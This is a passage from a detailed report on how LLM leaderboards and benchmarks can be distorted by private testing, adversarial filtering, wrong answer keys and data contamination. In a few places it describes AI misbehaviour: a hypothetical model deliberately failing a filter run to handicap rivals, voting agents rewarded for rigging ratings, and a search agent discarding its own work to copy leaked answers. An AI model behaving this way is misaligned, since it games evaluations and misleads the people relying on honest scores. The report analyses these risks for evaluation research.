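They also found large differences in access to data. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of all battle data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Developers can use the questions to prepare for the leaderboard. The researchers increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in one model's additional training from zero to 70%. This raised its win rate against a Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site, while its MMLU score fell slightly.

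Private testing and extra data mostly help a developer overtake its rivals. Removing old models is closer to the three-model example, because it can change the ratings of the models that stay. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the organisers had officially retired only 47. In a simulation with four models, the mix of questions gradually changed and one model dropped out halfway. Its absence pushed one remaining model below its proper place and lifted the other two.

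Several of the researchers disclosed that they had a stake in the matter because they worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that their model appeared in fewer battles than its competitors.

### The reply and the new rules

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to any developer. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and that a language model, rather than human voters, judges the answers on ArenaHard.

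The most important disagreement was about the advantage from private testing. The researchers' simulation suggested gains of 50 points or more. LMArena replied that the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that this advantage would fade as new votes came in. Even 11 points would move a model up three or four places if the top 20 models were spread evenly over 56 points.

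New votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from choosing a version that voters really prefer, which the operators consider a benefit. In an early reaction reported by The Decoder, they said it was good if testing helped models satisfy millions of people. They were less relaxed when Meta entered a special version of Llama 4. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, they said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and they promised to add the version that people could download.

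Arena's April 2026 rules adopt some of the critics' suggestions. If a developer tested a model before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and adjusts its score calculation to account for how often each model appears. However, developers can still test several private versions, and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to strictly limit private versions and permanently publish every score.

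### How few votes can decide first place

Even without rigging, first place can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues searched several sets of past votes for the ones that mattered most, removed them, and recalculated the ratings. These are the smallest removals they found that changed the leader, with people as the judges in every case:

| Leaderboard | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
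|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it past another version of GPT-4 and into first place. Unexpected results affect ratings more, so losing a battle that a model had a 95% chance of winning lowers its rating nearly twice as much as losing an even one.

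Huang and colleagues searched for the worst case, and two randomly chosen votes would almost never change the ranking. The two GPT-4 versions were also nearly tied. Two models one question apart on a fixed test are similarly placed, so the finding is better evidence of a near tie than of a flaw peculiar to voting. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's rankings were more robust because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, but it also compared only six models.

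Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, showing the best and worst ranks the model could hold within the margins of error. A sponsor who looks only at first place may ignore the spread.

### What separate scoring avoids, and why people still vote

A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on a fixed test scores 80. Entering copies of a rival or retiring another model doesn't change that score, and there are no votes to rig.

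Voting leaderboards lack the protection of separate scoring, but they give the models themselves little opportunity for sabotage. In a battle, a model answers the question without seeing its opponent's answer, so its normal way to win is to write something the voter prefers. It is the voters, developers and organisers who can exploit the link between ratings. That would change if a developer used AI agents to cast votes and rewarded them when its own model rose. Training could then strengthen rigging, much as it could when a model judges its rivals' answers.

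People accept these risks because voting can measure things that an answer key can't, such as which of two wedding speeches is better or which explanation a beginner will find easier to follow. Voting is also easy to expand, since visitors supply both the questions and the judgements. Hays and colleagues consider it a major advantage that people judge the models while using them for their own purposes.

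Arena also argues that fixed tests stop working once models can detect that they are being tested, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026.

Visitors keep supplying new questions, so the leaderboard's organisers don't have to write them or work out the answers. When models master a fixed test, its organisers have to find harder questions. Some of the visitors' questions are repeats. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

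## Tests built from the questions that current models get wrong

Organisers can find harder questions through adversarial filtering. They collect a large pool of questions, run one or more chosen models on it, discard the questions those models answer correctly, and publish the rest. They then score every model separately, as on any fixed test. But the questions depend on what the chosen models got wrong, so the models are linked at the first of the five stages, the choice of questions.

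### Two equally good models

Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and both are right on 50 of them. The organisers run A and discard everything it gets right:

| Who answers correctly | In the pool | Left after filtering against A |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 0 |
| Only A | 10 | 0 |
| Only B | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

On the published test, A scores 0 out of 40 and B scores 10, or 25%. If the organisers had filtered the questions with B instead, the scores would be reversed. The models are equally good, so the choice of filter alone decides which ranks first.

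B still cannot harm A by taking the published test. Developers who select models by these scores favour models whose knowledge differs from A's.

A model can harm its rivals during the filter run, because its answers there help determine which questions they will face. Suppose the organisers run both A and B and keep only the questions that both miss. If both models do their best, 30 questions remain and each model scores 0 on them. If A deliberately answers everything wrongly, only B's answers remove questions. The 40 that remain include the ten that only A can answer, so A later scores 25%. B still scores 0, but it now ranks below A instead of tying with it.

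If A is the only model in the filter, it can even lower B's score. If A deliberately misses the ten questions that only it can answer, those questions are added to the test and B's score falls from 25% to 20%. The model itself can therefore harm a rival on a test that looks completely isolated. A would have to recognise that it was in a filter run and guess which questions B can't answer. The papers on recent filtered tests report no such behaviour. A's developer could achieve much the same thing more simply by supplying a weak version of its model for the filter.

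### Luck, and filters with several models

A would rarely score exactly 0, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose A always gets 50 of the 100 questions right, has a 50% chance of getting each of another 20 right, and never gets the other 30. In the filter run it answers 60 correctly, as before, which leaves the 30 it never gets and ten uncertain ones it happened to miss. When A takes the published test of 40 questions, it gets about five right and scores about 12.5%. If the organisers run A twice and discard any question it gets right at least once, about five uncertain questions remain and A's score drops to about 7%.

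In general, if p is A's chance of answering a question correctly, that question survives a single run with probability 1 − p. A's expected score on the published test is then roughly

Σp(1 − p) / Σ(1 − p)

where both sums run over the whole pool. A second model with the same chances on every question, but no part in the filter, would expect the same score. A fresh run therefore makes up for A's bad luck in the filter. The rest of the gap to B's 25% comes from differences in what the two models know.

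*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, shows this partial recovery. The models used to filter the questions should have been left with almost no correct answers, but the four that had filtered all types of question scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished test. Phan and colleagues attribute this to random variation, including lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and warn that small differences near zero are little evidence of progress.

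Adding models to the filter extends the handicap to each of them. If the test keeps only the 30 questions that A and B both miss, they tie at 0. Suppose a third model, C, also answers 60 of the original 100 correctly, including three of those 30. C scores 10%. Its lead is smaller than B's 25-point lead was, because filtering with both A and B removes most of the questions C can answer, but C still ranks above two models that are just as good.

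### From SWAG to a test of fairness

Adversarial filtering became popular when language models began to outscore people on standard tests. The 2018 benchmark SWAG asked models to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Models also wrote the wrong options and filtered out easy questions. HellaSwag followed in 2019 with stronger models in the filter. Adversarial NLI, from 2020, tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. People wrote questions while a model answered them, and kept trying until they found ones it got wrong. Winogrande, the pronoun test from Chen and colleagues' tuning experiment, comes from the same period and is also adversarially filtered.

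Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested whether the choice of filtering model biases the result. They took four existing datasets, two for language inference and two for common sense, and filtered each with 18 models in turn. They then scored all 18 models on every filtered version.

Their filter, an algorithm called AFLite, trains 64 simple classifiers to predict each question's answer from the filtering model's internal representation of the question, rather than marking the model's own answers. Each classifier is trained on a random part of the training data. AFLite discards the questions that at least three-quarters of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process until few questions drop out. With most models, the first round removed more than half the questions.

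The filtered tests were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, an inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After Phang and colleagues filtered it with their strongest model, no model scored above 45%. Random guessing would score about 33%.

The rankings also changed with the filter. Phang and colleagues partly attribute this to close scores, since a few answers can move a model several places when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. But chance should move models up as well as down, and no model rose when it was ranked on questions it had filtered itself. All of them dropped several places except the weakest, which were already at or near the bottom.

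Adversarial NLI showed a similar pattern. RoBERTa-Large, which people had tried to fool in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on the questions from those rounds, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues treat this as weaker evidence than their filtering experiment, because few such datasets exist and only two of their 18 models had served as targets.

Phang and colleagues used models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, trained each one for the task before testing it, and filtered with only one model at a time. Their study is good evidence that filtering can be unfair to the filtering model, but a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect on today's tests, which usually filter with several much larger models.

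A more recent experiment suggests that newer models still differ in which items they can answer after filtering. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) used a related filter on a bank of legal multiple-choice questions. It showed a model the answer options without the question and removed every item the model still got right, since such items don't test legal knowledge. About two-thirds of the bank remained. With the questions hidden, the model used for filtering got 20% of the remaining items right, while GPT-5.6, which wasn't used for filtering, got 52%. On another of the study's measures, ten of twelve models not used for filtering could extract almost nothing from the options alone, so only a few such models may have an advantage.

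### Who filters against whom

A developer that builds a test could use the filter against its competitors. If A's developer runs only B in the filter, B scores 0 and A scores 25%, though neither model has changed and every answer key may be correct. The harm would come from the developer rather than from either model, and it would be hard to notice if the developer didn't name the filtering models.

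The main AI companies that have published filtered tests have mostly used their own models, rather than their rivals', to make them harder. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI filtered with its own models. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning test from Google DeepMind that Google's models helped to make harder. *FrontierScience* (2026) explains that OpenAI also used its internal models for a test of expert-level science. Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, comes from two organisations that don't compete for the top of the rankings, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI.

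| Test | Built by | Models in the filter | What could stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | OpenAI | OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4 | Questions with at least one wrong answer out of four |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plus o1-mini and o1-preview on text-only questions | Questions every model missed; on multiple choice, one model could be right |
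| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Flash and a Gemini 2.0 "thinking" model | Tasks on which both models scored below 70% |
| FrontierScience | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal models | Questions the models answered wrongly |

These filters differ greatly in strength. A question that GPT-4 answers correctly 80% of the time has a 59% chance of entering SimpleQA, because one wrong answer in four attempts is enough. The question can enter a test like Humanity's Last Exam only if the same model misses it on its single attempt, which happens 20% of the time.

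Kazemi and colleagues adjusted whole tasks instead of discarding single questions, and sometimes studied how a Gemini model solved them. In one task, models had to work out whether a long logical expression was true. Lengthening the expressions didn't make the task harder, because the model wrote each one as a line of Python code and evaluated it directly. So the researchers built expressions from smaller statements in words and mathematics. Such changes target one model's methods, although they may well make the task harder for other models too.

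OpenAI says it expects FrontierScience to be "somewhat biased against these models relative to others". None of these documents contains evidence that a developer chose its filter to hurt a rival. A developer has a practical reason to filter with its own models, since it can run them cheaply and before release. It may also gain from the bias later, because a low score for the current model makes its successor's improvement look larger.

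The filters' effect on the rankings is harder to determine. Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models to check whether SimpleQA was hard only for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 38.2%, so the test was hard for both. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38.0%. Claude could have led on this measure because it declined questions it was likely to get wrong, or because a filter removed questions GPT-4o could answer.

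xAI's Grok 2, which was not used to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam, scored 3.0% on the test. That was just above GPT-4o but below the other three models used to filter every type of question, so any advantage from being left out of the filter was too small to put Grok 2 ahead of them. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was also left out, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, compared with 7.8% for o1. The filter may explain some of that gap, but o3-mini was also newer and did particularly well in mathematics, the test's main subject.

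Comparing the models on the unfiltered pool would distinguish between the two explanations. In the example, A and B both score 60% on the full pool, but A scores 0% and B scores 25% on the published test, so the filter must have created the gap.

### Wrong answers pass the filter

A filter that keeps questions models appear to get wrong also keeps questions they answer correctly but whose answer key is wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key. If the filtering model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly, 97 of those remain. Its answers never match the key on the 30 faulty questions, so all 30 remain too. The published test has 127 questions, and almost a quarter of them have a wrong key, compared with 3% of the original pool. A better filtering model raises this share. If it answered 99% of the sound questions correctly, about three-quarters of the published test would be faulty.

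Phang and colleagues saw signs of this. Five people had labelled each question in the two inference datasets, and on average about 88% of them agreed on the label. Among the questions that survived the strongest filter, agreement was only 73%. These questions may be mislabelled, ambiguous, or ones that careful people also get wrong, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

Humanity's Last Exam was particularly exposed to wrong answer keys. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, partly for prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. They made more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and about 13,000 succeeded. If 3% of all attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those had stumped the models, they would have made up 16% of the successful questions.

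Human reviewers with graduate degrees then selected and refined the questions in two rounds. But the organisers did not expect them to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is often not enough to find a mistake when a question is written to be at the limit of expert knowledge.

Several groups have since looked for such mistakes, and their estimates depend heavily on what they count:

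- FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that conflicted with published research or were misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.
- Phan and colleagues had experts review a sample of 200 questions, with a chance for the original authors to reply, and estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers.
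- *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions closely and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or made no physical sense.

Phan and colleagues also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions in response to FutureHouse. They found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. They argue for several reviewers and a reply from the author, because one expert may miss a decisive fact, such as a result in a decades-old paper. That is a fair point about the size of the estimate, but even 18% is a large share of the questions.

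Some questions are faulty because they have more than one defensible answer. The official solution to one physics question about metal fatigue assumes a limit of 10 million loading cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice. A model that picks one million is marked wrong, and a filter that selects for questions models get wrong then keeps the question.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions with outside experts, several AI models and a final decision by their own experts. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. This doesn't mean that only 668 had correct answers, since many revisions concerned the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. They then ran several models on the text-only questions, before and after the corrections:

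| Model | Original test | Corrected test | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
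| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or official answer the researchers changed. Every model did far better on these questions after the changes, which suggests that the models had often been right and the answer key wrong. The errors had lowered some models' scores more than others, and GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on these questions. On the full test, the order stayed the same apart from a broken tie, but GPT-5.2's gap to the leader shrank from about 7 points to 5.

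The corrected scores may be slightly too high. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find faulty questions, so they were more likely to notice errors that had lowered the models' scores than errors that had raised them. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

Answer keys can also be wrong without filtering. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flawed questions, solutions or grading in all six physics benchmarks it audited. On the questions from one benchmark that passed the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 87%, compared with a reported 32% on the whole benchmark. The two figures cover different questions, so the true improvement is unknown, but mistakes are evidently common wherever the questions are difficult enough. Filtering for questions that models get wrong then increases the share of mistakes, which also limits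 the score that even a perfect model can reach.

### Competitors who correct each other's tests

Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, many of them on its Qwen models, which compete on Humanity's Last Exam. Google's *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) similarly corrected OpenAI's SimpleQA by removing duplicates, balancing the topics, checking the sources and reducing the test to 1,000 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the new version, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.

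Correcting a test gives a developer some of the power that filtering does. The developer can look hardest for errors in the questions its own model misses and ignore errors that lower its rivals' scores. It might do this without intending to cheat, because its engineers study their own model's failures most closely.

The results for Humanity's Last Exam show little sign of this. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points from the corrections, while the other models in the table gained between 7.8 and 11.5. Google's first place on its own version of SimpleQA is harder to interpret. Its model may have been the best, but a revised test can also favour its maker unintentionally. Wei and colleagues had estimated an error rate of only about 3% in the original, so correcting the answer key alone could not have changed the scores much, though the new balance of topics could have.

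### Why organisers filter anyway

The main defence of adversarial filtering is that an unfiltered test may no longer measure anything useful. By early 2025 the leading models scored over 90% on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, the predecessor of Google's harder test. A question that every model answers correctly adds the same point to every score, so removing it loses no information about which model is better. Filtering does damage when it removes questions that only some of the models can answer.

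The models used for filtering also soon fall behind. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the best available when they filtered Humanity's Last Exam, but a year later their scores were no longer needed to compare the leading models. Their successors may have inherited some of the same weaknesses. If so, the handicap was too small to keep them from the top ranks. In Zhai and colleagues' results, the top four models all come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the three companies whose models did the filtering.

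Organisers can limit the bias while it lasts. Filtering with models from several companies at least avoids singling one out, although four of the six models that filtered text questions for Humanity's Last Exam came from OpenAI. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) describes a gentler filter that selected whole groups of tasks. Its organisers started with 599 tasks, grouped into simulated settings, and kept the ten groups on which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the lowest average scores. A task in one of those groups could stay even if all three models did well on it, so the filter didn't systematically remove each model's successes.

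Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering models to judge how hard the test is. In a ranking, organisers could mark the filtering models or list them separately. The bias could also extend to newer models from the same families, which may share training data, and therefore mistakes, with the models that did the filtering. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, checks for this by comparing 15 models from the families used in its filter with three from other families, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2, on each of 2,345 questions.

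None of these measures removes wrong answer keys. Phang and colleagues point out that filtering with several models would still favour questions on which people disagree, and only checking the answers can fix that. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers opened a public scheme for reporting errors, paid attention to questions that a simple web search could answer, and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will keep correcting and extending. If they filter new questions with the leading models at the time, they will handicap those models when people most want to compare them.

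## Leaked test questions that reach every model, but not equally

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. AI developers collect much of their training text from the same websites. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers reach a model through its training text or through a web search during the test. The model can then give correct answers that it couldn't have worked out. This can happen by accident, but people can also leak questions or answers on purpose.

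### How the questions get into the training data

Some tests leak before anyone publishes them, because their makers took the questions from the web. SWE-bench pairs real bug reports from 12 open-source software projects with the fixes that programmers wrote, and many developers train their models on those same projects. Medical tests have a similar problem, since they use exam questions that exam-preparation websites and forums reprint.

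Benchmark papers often print sample questions. Organisers can make people register before they download a test, but anyone with access can then upload an open copy. This happened to Humanity's Last Exam on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets.

Leaked questions can also spread through AI models. A developer who trains a model on another model's answers may include test material that the other model memorised. Many developers also use models to rewrite existing text into additional training data, called synthetic data, which can contain leaked questions in different words.

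Outsiders can rarely check for leaks directly, because most companies keep their training data private. The developers of Olmo 3 published theirs, which allowed Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) to search it for *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. One dataset held exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported the model's score. That score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in the training stage that used the dataset, probably because of the copies. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against treating Olmo as unusually contaminated, since they found the problem only because its developers were more open than most.

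### How a leak can change the order

Let q be a model's true ability, meaning the share of questions it can answer without a leak. Let k be the share of the remaining questions whose answers it has memorised. Then

measured score = q + k(1 − q)

Suppose model A has a true ability of 70% and model B 66%:

| Share of missed questions memorised | A's score | B's score | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
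| None | 70.0% | 66.0% | A |
| 20% for both | 76.0% | 72.8% | A |
| 5% for A, 20% for B | 71.5% | 72.8% | B |

If k is the same for both models, their scores rise but A stays ahead, though its lead shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. If B has memorised more, it can pass A. When A's k is 5%, B needs a k of just over 16%, or just over 8% if B's true ability is 69%.

B's leak doesn't lower A's score, so contamination normally gives a model no way to harm a rival. But it undermines the other argument for separate scoring, that a score reflects how good a model is. A developer who selects on these scores would keep B, the weaker model. Careful developers also lose out, because if A's developer found and removed the leaked questions, A's score would fall to 70%, even further behind B's.

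### How unequal the leaks are

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave two models of similar size the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions correctly, while Llama answered 2.4%. On a newer test, neither model could complete a single question. These rates are strong evidence that Qwen had seen far more of MATH-500 than Llama had, but they are not estimates of k, because Qwen could have solved many of the problems anyway.

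This leak had already misled researchers. Several groups had reported that Qwen improved on MATH-500 even when they trained it with random rewards. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards brought no reliable improvement. They concluded that the earlier training had mostly helped Qwen recall memorised answers.

Such differences seem uncommon among older public models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 models on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and ranked them again on reworded questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means the same order, and no model moved more than three places. Only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed clear signs that the model had gained more from leaks than its peers.

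That is reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but less so about the top places. If first and second place swapped in a ranking of 47 models and nothing else changed, the correlation would still be 0.9999. The models also came from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that their method can miss contamination in newer models trained to reason at length.

### Looking for leaks

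The simplest check is to search the training data for long strings of text that also appear in the test. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for matches of 13 words in a row. Only someone with the training data can do this, and the search misses reworded questions.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much developers' filters miss. They used AI models to search part of Olmo 3's training data for problems that matched test problems in substance. They found a match for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site Codeforces. When they applied the filters that leading developers use, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches. Together, the filters removed about 11% of the Codeforces matches and less than 1% of the MBPP matches.

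Training on reworded test questions can raise a model's score even on questions that never leaked, an effect the formula leaves out. In one experiment, researchers trained three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 reworded versions of questions from one half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without the reworded questions, although for Olmo 3 part of the gap arose because the comparison model got worse. This resembles training for the test, but the developer may not know it is happening.

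Another way to find leaks is to write a fresh copy of the test and see whether a model does worse on it. An early example, a 2024 set of new school arithmetic problems called GSM1k, produced evidence of contamination in many model families. But it is hard to make the copy exactly as difficult as the original. When Xiao and Cheng compared original and reworded questions from HellaSwag, even clean models did about 21 points worse on the reworded ones, so Xiao and Cheng had to subtract this effect before looking for leaks. They tested their method on eight models that other researchers had deliberately trained on reworded test questions, and it missed all eight. Comparing scores on the reworded questions with scores on entirely new ones did reveal the leak.

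Researchers can also look for unusual confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and it tends to give memorised text a high probability. But it does the same for any predictable text. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tested two standard confidence measures on 11 models with known training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the measures scored only 0.585 and 0.599.

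Their own method, which compares a model's predictions before and after the model sees similar documents, scored 0.952. Such documents tend to help with unfamiliar text but interfere with memorised text. The method did not work well on leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and the results for Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models were unclear. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that even brief reinforcement learning can hide the signs of a leak while the model keeps its inflated score.

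### Agents that look up the answers

A model with no leaked questions in its training data can still find them if it has web access during the test. In mid-2025, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. Their paper, *Search-Time Data Contamination*, reports that on about 3% of the questions, the agents found copies of the tests with answers on Hugging Face. In one case, an agent discarded its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

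When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the leaks affected 3.4% of questions, a drop of that size would change the total score by only about half a point, which is enough to decide a close ranking but not to explain a lead of several points. The leaks also didn't reach all models equally. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

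Leaks can be much more common on older tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six medical benchmarks. On one, their main agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. They also tried three other agents on 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on the American medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of them, Step Deep Research for 9, and Valyu Deep Research for none.

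Yet Gemini scored 99% with web search and 97% without it. Its q in the formula is 0.97, so finding every answer could add at most 3 points. Valyu had found no MedQA answers, possibly because it relies on selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. When the researchers gave it a test built from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

The researchers estimate that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. That estimate may be too high, because they detected full answers for only three of those questions, which could have added about 2 points at most. The rest would have to come from partial leaks, answers they failed to detect, or differences in how hard the questions were.

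Search also lets one model's test run change another model's later score. If an agent finds test answers and its developer publishes the search logs, those answers can end up in a rival's training data. This breaks the isolation of separate scoring, but it normally helps the rival, though not always. Training Olmo 3 on one heavily altered version of the ZebraLogic puzzles lowered its accuracy on the originals by almost 9 points.

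### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to correct faults in the original SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty marking and contamination as the reasons.

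OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the grading programs required details that the task description never mentioned. One accepted a repair only if it included a function called "get_annotation". Others checked for features that the description hadn't requested. If nobody could solve these 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

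A model that has memorized the original fix can pass even when the grading is faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the task description didn't specify, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced it. Faulty grading therefore makes leaks more useful, because it creates questions that a model can answer from memory but not by skill.

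To look for leaks, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on every task. Each model could reproduce the original repair or parts of the task description for at least some tasks. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini produced a repair from the task's ID alone.

GPT-5 could see the correct repairs and might have hinted at them, so OpenAI used another model to check whether it had. The exact quotations are strong evidence of contamination. However, OpenAI published examples rather than a rate for each model, and the examples don't show whether the leaks changed the ranking. OpenAI also competes on the test it was judging.

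It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for now. The same procedure found some leaks there too, but they were rarer and less serious, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

### What the remedies cost

Organisers can keep the questions private. For its GDPval test, OpenAI has professionals write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers, a process it says takes a lot of resources. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside groups could correct Humanity's Last Exam only because they could read the questions. And to test a model that runs on its developer's computers, evaluators still have to send the questions there.

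Even perfect secrecy doesn't prevent every kind of leak. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds and argue that private questions prevent only the kind where the test itself enters the training data. A private test of medical genetics, for example, might use published case reports. A model that has read the reports may know the answers without having seen the questions.

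Renewing a benchmark regularly gives its questions less time to leak. But someone has to write and check each new edition, and evaluators have to rerun older models if they want comparable scores. New questions that closely follow an old pattern may also favour models trained on that pattern, as the MuSR experiment suggests.

A much easier measure is for organisers to add a canary string to a test, a unique piece of text that lets developers recognise the test and remove it from their training data. This works only if every copy includes the string, and Han and colleagues found that people had removed it from some copies.

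Evaluators can block agents from websites that host the answers, but they are unlikely to find every copy, and strict blocking also removes useful information. Perplexity's most thorough agent scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with web search as without it, and most of that gain remained when only Hugging Face was blocked. Wang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same closed collection of documents. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test no longer measures how well an agent handles the open web.

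A search leak happens during a particular run, so the test's makers can't guarantee that later results will be clean. Whoever runs the test has to check what the agent looked up each time. Angulo and colleagues had two reviewers examine 41 model reports and evaluation papers and found none that addressed all five kinds of contamination, although the reviewers often disagreed about which kinds were relevant.

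## Whether a developer could lower a rival's score by planting data

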